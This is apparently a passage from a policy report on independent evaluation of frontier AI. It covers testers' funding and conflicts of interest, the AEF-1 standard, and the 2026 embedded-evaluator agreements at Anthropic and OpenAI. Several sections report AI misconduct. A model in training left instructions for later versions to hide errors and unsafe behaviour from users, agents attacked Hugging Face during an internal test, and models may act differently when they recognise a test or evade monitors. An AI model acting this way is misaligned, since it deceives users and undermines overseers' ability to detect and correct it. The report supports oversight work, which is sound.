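*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) takes a similar view of access, arguing that independence depends on who controls the computing power, data, funding and models, as well as on the evaluator. It recommends that access terms be written down, shared with all participants and valid for several years, and that each participant receive computing power directly. It found that Kenya's access in a joint exercise on testing AI agents came through the exercise itself. The public record did not show how long that access would last. A team in that position could be unable to repeat the test a month later, even if it took part honestly.

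The inequality leaves out one way reports can become milder. Suppose ten honest testers vary in how strict they are, and companies rehire the five whose reports they liked best. After a few years the strict testers have closed or moved to other work, and the average report is milder even though no tester has softened a report. Codes of conduct can't prevent this, because nobody has broken one. The only effective remedy is to stop the tested companies from choosing their testers.

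### Small testers, very large developers

METR is among the best-funded independent testers, and its budget has grown very quickly. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. These figures aren't quite comparable, since donors may spread a commitment over several years.

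| | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR (non-profit) | About $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026; $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 | Fewer than 50 full-time |
| Vals AI (for-profit) | A $40 million funding round announced in August 2026 | Roughly 30, up from eight |
| Leading developers | Tens of billions of dollars raised | Thousands |

Money no longer seems to be METR's main limit. METR estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, or $15 million in total. It has since secured $71 million, more than four times that amount. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was short of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR was advertising salaries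 of up to $503,000 at the time. Even if it paid 50 people that much, the $71 million would cover their salaries for almost three years.

The wider field is less healthy than one well-funded organisation might suggest. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced who carried out and paid for every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside testers worked with several developers, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate. The money came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed some outside testing and some funding ties.

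### What each source of money buys

| Source | What it buys | Whom or what it may favour |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the tested company | A quick start, and a budget that grows with the work | That company |
| A pooled levy on developers | Steady income that no single company controls | The industry as a whole |
| Public funds | Staying power and a public mandate | The government of the day |
| Philanthropy | Work that no customer would pay for | The donors' beliefs and investments |
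| Insurers | Close attention to losses | Harms that insurers can price |

Companies like paying fees because the work can start at once. Anthropic is directly paying the evaluators it has brought in from Accenture, a consulting firm that also promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent, and that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". That statement is useful because it comes from a company that pays fees, though it doesn't commit Anthropic to a date.

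Tech Policy Press describes one version of a pool, an AI Assessment Fund that developers would pay into. The payments need not be large. Brundage and colleagues estimate that four moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audits a year at each of five developers would cost at least $20 million, or $4 million per company. If the fund were voluntary, each company could still threaten the testers, because its departure would cut the fund's income by a fifth. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. But if all five companies disliked a conclusion, such as a finding that the whole industry should slow down, the levy would protect the testers only if the companies had no say in how the fund spent the money.

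A publicly funded team needs no money from the companies, but it depends on politicians, who can cut its budget as easily as a developer can cancel a contract. A multi-year grant paid through a body that ministers don't run would protect the team better than an annual one.

Philanthropy has paid for most of METR's work, and testers have different rules about which donations they accept. METR won't accept money from employees of frontier AI companies, or money given at their direction. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), along with organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. Transluce, another non-profit tester, does accept money from developers' employees and publishes how much. According to its *Independence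 and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money was donated without conditions, and no developer itself paid Transluce.

METR's rule is the safer one. Transluce is admirably exact in disclosing its funding, but people at two companies supplied 38% of its revenue, and losing that much would hurt even if the donors had attached no conditions. Such gifts may become much larger. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged, without naming recipients, to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* projects could come to $37.8 billion. A tester that accepted some of this money would have a donor who could give more whenever Anthropic's value rose.

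Insurers have an unusual reason to want accurate test results, because they pay when a system fails. Brundage and colleagues want them to help fund public assessments of audit quality, and want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. But an insurer has no direct financial stake in losses above the policy limit. If the most it can pay is $100 million, it loses the same amount whether an accident costs $100 million or $10 billion. Insurers could therefore help pay for tests of ordinary failures, but they are poor sponsors for tests of catastrophic ones.

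A team with several sources of funding could use a compulsory levy to pay for routine tests of every developer, and philanthropy to pay for work on subjects that neither companies nor ministers want examined. The team would still need a rule for deciding who tests whom, and the best evidence on such rules comes from factories in western India.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested whether auditors become more honest when the company they audit stops choosing and paying them. The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system. The rest kept choosing and paying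 their own auditors.

The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the old one, presumably because they expected the regulator to see their true readings.

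Random assignment and central payment lowered B, because a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor. The repeat measurements raised q, and the bonus for accuracy gave auditors something to lose. Since the researchers introduced the first three changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Central payment is the easiest part to copy in AI. Collecting the money would be simple because there are so few developers, and it poses no scientific problem. Random assignment is much harder. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and far fewer of them can test for any particular danger. If only three teams can judge whether a model helps with biological weapons, each will meet the same developer again within a few rounds. After the organisers exclude teams with conflicts of interest, there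 may be too few left to assign at random.

Repeat measurements would work for only some of the AI tests. A second engineer can measure the dust from a chimney, and a second red team can rerun an attack to see whether it still works, or compare the final report with the testers' notes. But two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model's advice would help a terrorist, which would also make it difficult to pay testers a bonus for accuracy. A bonus for finding flaws is possible, but it would encourage testers to exaggerate.

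The Gujarat results may not carry over to AI for two more reasons. Plants there had to let an auditor in, whereas an AI developer can usually refuse an assigned tester it dislikes unless a law says otherwise. The old audits were also so bad that there was plenty of room for improvement, and nothing suggests that AI testers misreport on anything like that scale. The lesson that does apply to AI is that who hires and pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports.

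### The AEF-1 standard and the open letter

Testers have so far tried to protect their independence mainly by setting conditions for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes a standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), with a checklist for evaluators to fill in for each evaluation. Under the standard, the company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose any conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including shares in the company or its competitors and staff who also work for either.

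METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters of the AEF-1 standard. In its AEF-1 disclosure, SecureBio said that it had only four business days with Astra and that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The standard made this shortage public but did not get SecureBio more time.

The Forum followed this with an open letter after several AI companies offered to take in outside evaluators. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets out five conditions:

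1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. At a minimum, frontier companies don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. **Different viewpoints.** Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
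3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **No retaliation.** Evaluators have protection from vengeful lawsuits, and funding that they can expect to continue after an unflattering report.
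5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders, and can talk to staff one to one.

The second condition may be the most valuable. If two teams from different organisations examine the same evidence, a team that considers softening its report has to allow for the possibility that the other won't. This condition would also suit a cross-sector team, whose members are likely to disagree. Steady funding, under the fourth condition, would lower B, although nothing in the letter expressly stops a company from declining to renew an agreement. The letter's protections also cover evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. Two of the people OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

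Many of the signatories run testing organisations and stand to gain if companies accept the conditions. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, but it means testers have largely defined what counts as their own independence from the industry.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's members meet the letter's first condition. He describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if a charity linked to BP and Shell funded those companies' inspectors. He considers an evaluator independent if a reasonable outsider would trust it, a test he takes partly from METR's own policy on conflicts of interest.

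He expects defenders to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that individual good faith doesn't fix a structure the public has no reason to trust. His argument is persuasive about trust but weaker as evidence of bias, because he maps connections without identifying a report that any of them softened.

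Donors may also push the team in the other direction, toward alarming findings. People who fund research on catastrophic risk probably believe the risk is real, and they may prefer an alarming report to a dull one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies and is open to capture (control by the interests it should check) by both industry and ideology. The bias from a donor's shares might offset the bias from a donor's fears, but it would be rash to rely on that. Raising money from donors with other priorities, such as consumer protection or preventing discrimination, would be a better safeguard.

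People involved in the Forum responded to the first essay by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He was not reassured, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists what he considers loopholes in it:

- **Recent employment.** The checklist question on employment covers only staff who work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. It misses people who have just left, past consultants and anyone with a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.
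- **Competitors.** The standard bars control by the company under test but not by its rivals. Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026, had taken an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could carry on. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control.
- **Family and friends.** In his invented example, an evaluator leaves an AI company and gives his shares to his sister, and no specific question in the checklist catches it.
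- **Future access.** An evaluator who worries about being shut out next time has a conflict that the standard cannot address.
- **Donors' stakes.** A charity can fund an evaluator without the evaluator having to disclose what the charity's backers own.

Bak-Coleman's real cases are less damning than his invented one. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. The checklist didn't ask about job talks, but METR disclosed them on its own website, which is Bak-Coleman's source. AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which an honest evaluator would read as covering a job offer, so the loophole protects evaluators who answer only the checklist's questions.

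Two of his other examples suggest that this happens. A researcher who had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o, a model whose system card lists him as a contributor. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his recent job. Neither example shows that the work was biased, but readers should have had the chance to judge.

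Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could add a four-year look-back, a question about job talks and another about donors' investments, and could bar control by competitors. That bar matters particularly for a team that tests several developers, because a rival's money could tempt the team to make a report too harsh. Dependence on future access is harder to address, because readers would learn of the temptation through disclosure but the temptation would remain. Written rights to publish help a little. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed that METR could publish without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. But such rights help less if the company can refuse to let anyone in the following year.

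### Staff who have worked on both sides

A rule against hiring anyone with ties to the AI industry would leave few candidates. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and Infobae reports that her staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects have close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on safety in the nuclear industry and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

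Former employees of AI developers are useful because they know which documents should exist and are harder to fool with a tidy presentation. Most of their conflicts of interest come from their past work, and a team can deal with these by requiring new staff to sell their shares and keeping them off their old employer's models for a while. People who hope to join a developer are a greater worry, because the developer has yet to decide whether to hire them.

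Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods both for people joining the team from developers and for those leaving it to join them. Testers are so scarce that a long ban on hiring from developers would hurt the team more than it protected it, and barring new hires from testing their former employer's models would achieve most of the same benefit. A ban on testers joining a company they have just evaluated is easier to justify, though it will put off some recruits unless the team pays well. Testers in job talks with a company should at least have to stop working on its evaluation immediately, because telling readers about the talks afterwards is too late to affect what the testers wrote.

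Even testers with no plans to leave can lose their independence if they spend months in a company's offices, make friends there and start to see its problems from its point of view. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* includes rotating testers as one of its safeguards for this reason. Each replacement has to learn the company's systems, so it would be sensible to change only a few people at a time.

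Recruiting from several sectors could also help. A professor on leave from a university, or an official on loan from a regulator, has a job to go back to and doesn't need one from a developer. The team would have to check who funds the professor's laboratory, since a developer's research grant could have the same effect as a job offer. It would also have to match salaries of up to half a million dollars, or persuade people to take less for a year or two.

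## The 2026 attempts to place outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. Embedded evaluators with this access could examine a model during training, read internal records and ask staff what had gone wrong. By the end of November both companies had chosen evaluators. Anthropic had said little about how its main arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, would work. OpenAI's agreements were detailed enough to show that outsiders would have much less access than employees.

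### From promises to agreements

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models. The first step was to embed outside evaluators, and in the essay Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match that commitment. He spoke of "employee-like access", according to NPR's story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but cautioned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. His concern was reasonable, since METR now works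 with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other organisations could replace it.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September, the day the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter. The signatories wanted embedded evaluators to independently assess serious incidents and how companies train, deploy and oversee their systems, as well as the models themselves.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes the part about evaluators as an agreement "to independent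 assessments of our safety controls". That description does not mention evaluators working inside the company or seeing what employees see, so a company could probably honour the accord without keeping Altman's promise.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. California had just sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and he suspects that it is retreating from that stronger promise to the accord's weaker one. He still welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and he thinks it chose good partners.

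### Why testing the finished model is too late

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model's last checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could use that time to start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. Second, much of the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Third, models can behave differently when they recognise a test.

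OpenAI's own research supports the case for evaluating models during training. While it was being trained, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outsider who tested only the finished model might have found it well behaved and never learned about the instructions.

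Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this kind of work, but the attack on Hugging Face also supports the argument. The agents attacked during a test inside OpenAI, so withholding a product from release would not have prevented the attack. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a company shouldn't release a product if it isn't confident in the product's safety, which is good advice about products but doesn't address internal tests.

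TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many researchers believe outsiders working permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the attack. This is hard to accept, because OpenAI's employees already had full access and did not stop it, and a few outsiders might easily have been looking at something else. More plausibly, they would have asked awkward questions about how OpenAI kept its agents apart.

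### Anthropic, Accenture and METR

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work at Anthropic. Faculty's staff will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's", which would let evaluators watch models in training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys them, and speak directly to Anthropic's staff. Evaluators could also report incidents and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

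Anthropic acknowledged that it was still working out many of the details and that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Readers therefore know what Accenture is supposed to be able to do, but they can't yet compare this with a set of terms, as they can for OpenAI and Apollo.

Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year. METR's recent commitments, about $71 million, are much smaller. The planned investment suggests that Accenture sees embedded evaluation as a serious line of business, though it doesn't show how much Anthropic pays Accenture.

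According to Anthropic, Accenture's main strength is its knowledge of how businesses and governments use AI. This should help it find failures that appear in ordinary work, though it is less obviously useful for finding a model that deceives its developer. Accenture also has a conflict of interest, because it promotes Anthropic's tools to its customers. A consultant who has just recommended a model to a client will not want to publish a report calling it unsafe. The open letter's first condition rules out evaluators with other significant business of this kind.

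In its replies, Anthropic mainly discusses the fee, which it presents as a short-term necessity. The partnership is also non-exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic promised to announce more evaluators within weeks, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers. That work would make Accenture less reliant on Anthropic's fees and let it compare several companies from the inside, but Accenture would still earn money by promoting Anthropic's tools.

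In September, METR was discussing taking part in the scheme using its own funding, and CNA reported in October that Anthropic had given it employee-level access to its models. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses industry money, but this only partly addresses the criticism because friendships and the prospect of future jobs could also affect its independence.

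Using both evaluators is better than using either alone. Accenture has a commercial reason to be lenient, but METR does not depend on Anthropic's customers and could expose an overly lenient report. This check works only if both evaluators examine some of the same evidence and can publish their disagreements. METR's heavily redacted assessment, published on 5 November, also shows that employee-level access does not guarantee an informative public report.

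### What OpenAI's four assessors will examine

On 22 September, OpenAI had set out what it wanted from assessors in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the document relies on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested against evidence, for example that a filter blocks a certain kind of request. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and states the assumptions and the remaining risk.

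OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence supported each safety case and whether staff had followed the case's conditions. Assessors would divide the work according to their expertise. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, and the right to request redactions.

The November agreements divide the work this way. Mowshowitz and ITPro quote most of the terms from OpenAI's announcement, while Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and Mother Jones add details of Transluce's work. METR will examine reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

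| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, test results, and monitoring systems with the behaviour they flagged |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems, which it analyses with its own software |
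| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later how well OpenAI's monitors catch such behaviour | A sample of checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough, and in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results to decide on release | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

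METR's first assessment is the closest to red teaming. OpenAI chose the training run, but within it METR can decide which failures to look for and change its experiments as it learns. It is looking for behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. But Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than METR proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. For the second assessment, of the monitors, the two sides had only a preliminary agreement and were still discussing the scope.

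Goodfire's work is the least independent of these attempts. OpenAI says that its own researchers are the main audience and will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and by the strict definition it is second-party testing. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its freedom, but an assessor whose main job is to help the company's researchers isn't well placed to tell the public when those researchers fail. Goodfire's work may still be more useful to OpenAI in practice than a critical report.

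In the second stage, in 2027, Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses test results when it decides whether a model is ready. Outsiders can't learn this by testing the model. This stage could be the most important part of the scheme, because a company can run excellent tests and then release the model regardless of the results.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims in two stages:

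1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

Apollo can check the first claim fairly directly. OpenAI will provide results from reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any reasoning the model wrote down. Apollo can look for attempts in which the model deceived someone and check whether those attempts received high rewards. If they often did, OpenAI was training the model to deceive, even if its engineers didn't intend to. Outsiders can also use training data to judge whether a good test result means much. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, has explained that they need it to find out whether a developer trained a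 model specifically to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down.

The third claim, about internal use, depends heavily on the fourth, about detection. If models can plan subversion without leaving a trace in their reasoning, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence that they never tried. Apollo would then have to rely more on its own tests, where models may behave well because they recognise that they are being tested.

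OpenAI has limited the assessment to agreed claims, models and periods. It can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is welcome but hard to enforce, because an assessor who can't see a document can't tell whether the company is protecting a trade secret or hiding a bad result.

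The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest people. Apollo must send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally attests to them. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August. Apollo would look for records that confirm this. If August falls outside the agreed period, it may find none and would then have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

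This rule has some merit, because people misremember things and a formal attestation commits the company to an answer. But it also lets OpenAI block any testimony that Apollo can't confirm, and outsiders most need staff testimony about things that no document records.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and one on the other three claims. Each will describe its methods, its limitations and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request redactions because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are good by the standards of earlier assessments, though readers may have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Apollo gave no start date, so its four months are unlikely to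 end before mid-March 2027.

### The terms against the open letter

The marks below compare the arrangements, as publicly known on 28 November 2026, with the five conditions in the open letter.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | **Partly met.** METR uses its own money, but Accenture takes fees and has other business with Anthropic | **Partly met.** OpenAI owns none of the four, but Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
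| Different viewpoints | **Partly met.** Two very different evaluators, with a promise of more | **Partly met.** Four evaluators with different skills, but all of them start with alignment and related safeguards |
| Transparency | **Partly met.** METR can publish without approval, subject to redactions; Accenture's rights are unknown | **Partly met.** Apollo can publish its conclusions and terms, but OpenAI can keep the evidence confidential |
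| No retaliation | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| Access | **Partly met.** Anthropic has promised employee-level access, and METR reportedly has it | **Unmet.** OpenAI limits the models, periods and questions, and chooses which staff may talk |

A stricter reader could conclude that Anthropic does not meet the independence criterion, because the letter asks companies to rely on independent evaluators and Accenture has the largest role. Anthropic's better mark for access may also be too generous. Critics can use Apollo's published terms to compare what OpenAI promised with what it delivered, but Anthropic has not yet described Accenture's access, which could look much narrower once it does.

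### Slack, approved staff and OpenAI's defence

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. A formal safety document records what a team decided, while the messages may show that an engineer objected or that a manager wanted to launch anyway. Von Arx also values interviews because employees can point out what outsiders are missing.

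Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the concern is reasonable. OpenAI has to check people before giving them access to an unreleased model, yet it could use the same power to keep out a researcher known for being strict. It could ease this worry by agreeing to reject people only for security reasons and letting the assessor report every rejection.

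OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and they have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Ahmad wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for assessing its safety claims.

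A better defence of the narrow scope is that outsiders can have more material than they can review. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not read all the transcripts they had, and six people would learn little from four months of looking around an entire company without a clear focus. Apollo Research's own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the agreement, proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims.

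But evaluators can have broad access even when the question is narrow. Apollo wants them to have the same access as employees, so that they can pursue a question even when the developer would rather they didn't. It also warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. OpenAI could keep the evaluation to Apollo's four claims and still let Apollo search Slack for messages about them. Legal advice and personal messages would have to stay private, but OpenAI could filter those out instead of forbidding the search.

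OpenAI's offer to consider extra interviews is also of limited use. It would help an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but not an employee who wants to raise a problem, perhaps one the company has missed, without a manager finding out.

### The disputed dismissals

Employees had another reason to be cautious in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Boise State Public Radio, the three later said they feared that OpenAI was backing away from its promise to embed evaluators.

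Two people OpenAI dismissed that autumn believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The timing and Korbak's role make their suspicion understandable but don't prove it, because a company can have an unrelated reason for dismissing someone who worked with evaluators.

After OpenAI announced the November agreements, Korbak wrote that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had employee-level access, instead of being hired for a specific job. Readers can check his criticism against Apollo's published terms without knowing why he was fired.

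The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee deciding whether to speak to Apollo knows that a colleague who dealt with evaluators has lost his job, and that Apollo would have to tell OpenAI if someone outside the approved list approached it. A written promise not to punish staff for speaking honestly to evaluators would help, particularly if someone outside management handled complaints.

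### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants for decades. Its regulations require operators to give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. Inspectors must follow the plant's security and radiation rules, but the operator can't choose the inspector or restrict the visit to an agreed list of questions. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

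The NRC can fine an operator, order changes or suspend its licence based on what inspectors find. Apollo and METR can publish a worrying conclusion about OpenAI, but they can't make OpenAI stop training a model. Federal rules also forbid operators to punish workers who take safety concerns to the NRC. Operators pay fees that cover most of the NRC's costs, but an operator that dislikes a report can't switch to another regulator.

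Nuclear inspectors also enforce detailed NRC rules about how a reactor should operate, while AI developers and evaluators are still arguing about what a good safety case contains. A law that copied all the NRC's powers would therefore be premature, but legislators wouldn't have to settle every technical standard before giving evaluators the right to enter companies, speak to staff in private and publish what they find.

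## Teams run or convened by governments

The American and British governments already have teams that test frontier models, but these teams have no right to inspect companies and test only what companies agree to show them. Because governments hold most of the classified threat information, several groups have proposed building a larger red team around a government agency. Their plans differ on which agency should run the team, how much of the work outsiders should do and what would make companies cooperate.

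### CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI is part of NIST, which writes standards and doesn't regulate companies. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It tests models for national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons, helps write voluntary standards, and is the industry's main government contact for such testing. Companies don't have to sign agreements with it, but Anthropic and OpenAI did so in August 2024, letting it test their models before and after release.

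CAISI has done this work on very little money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a think tank memo from June 2025, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of UK AISI's. The memo calls this funding precarious and mentions reports that NIST's offices are "crumbling". The real gap between the two budgets may be smaller, because the British figure the memo lists, £100 million (about $125 million), was UK AISI's initial funding, not a yearly budget.

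In July 2025, about 50 experts from government, industry and academia met in Washington to discuss AI and hacking. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), they worried that CAISI had too few staff and resources to explain to the rest of the government what AI companies were building. Without such explanations, officials have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose.

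CAISI's legal position is also weak, because Congress did not create it. In February 2026, four senators, two from each party, reintroduced a bill that the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) cites as part of an effort to establish CAISI in law. Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary can easily change CAISI's name and priorities, as one did in 2025.

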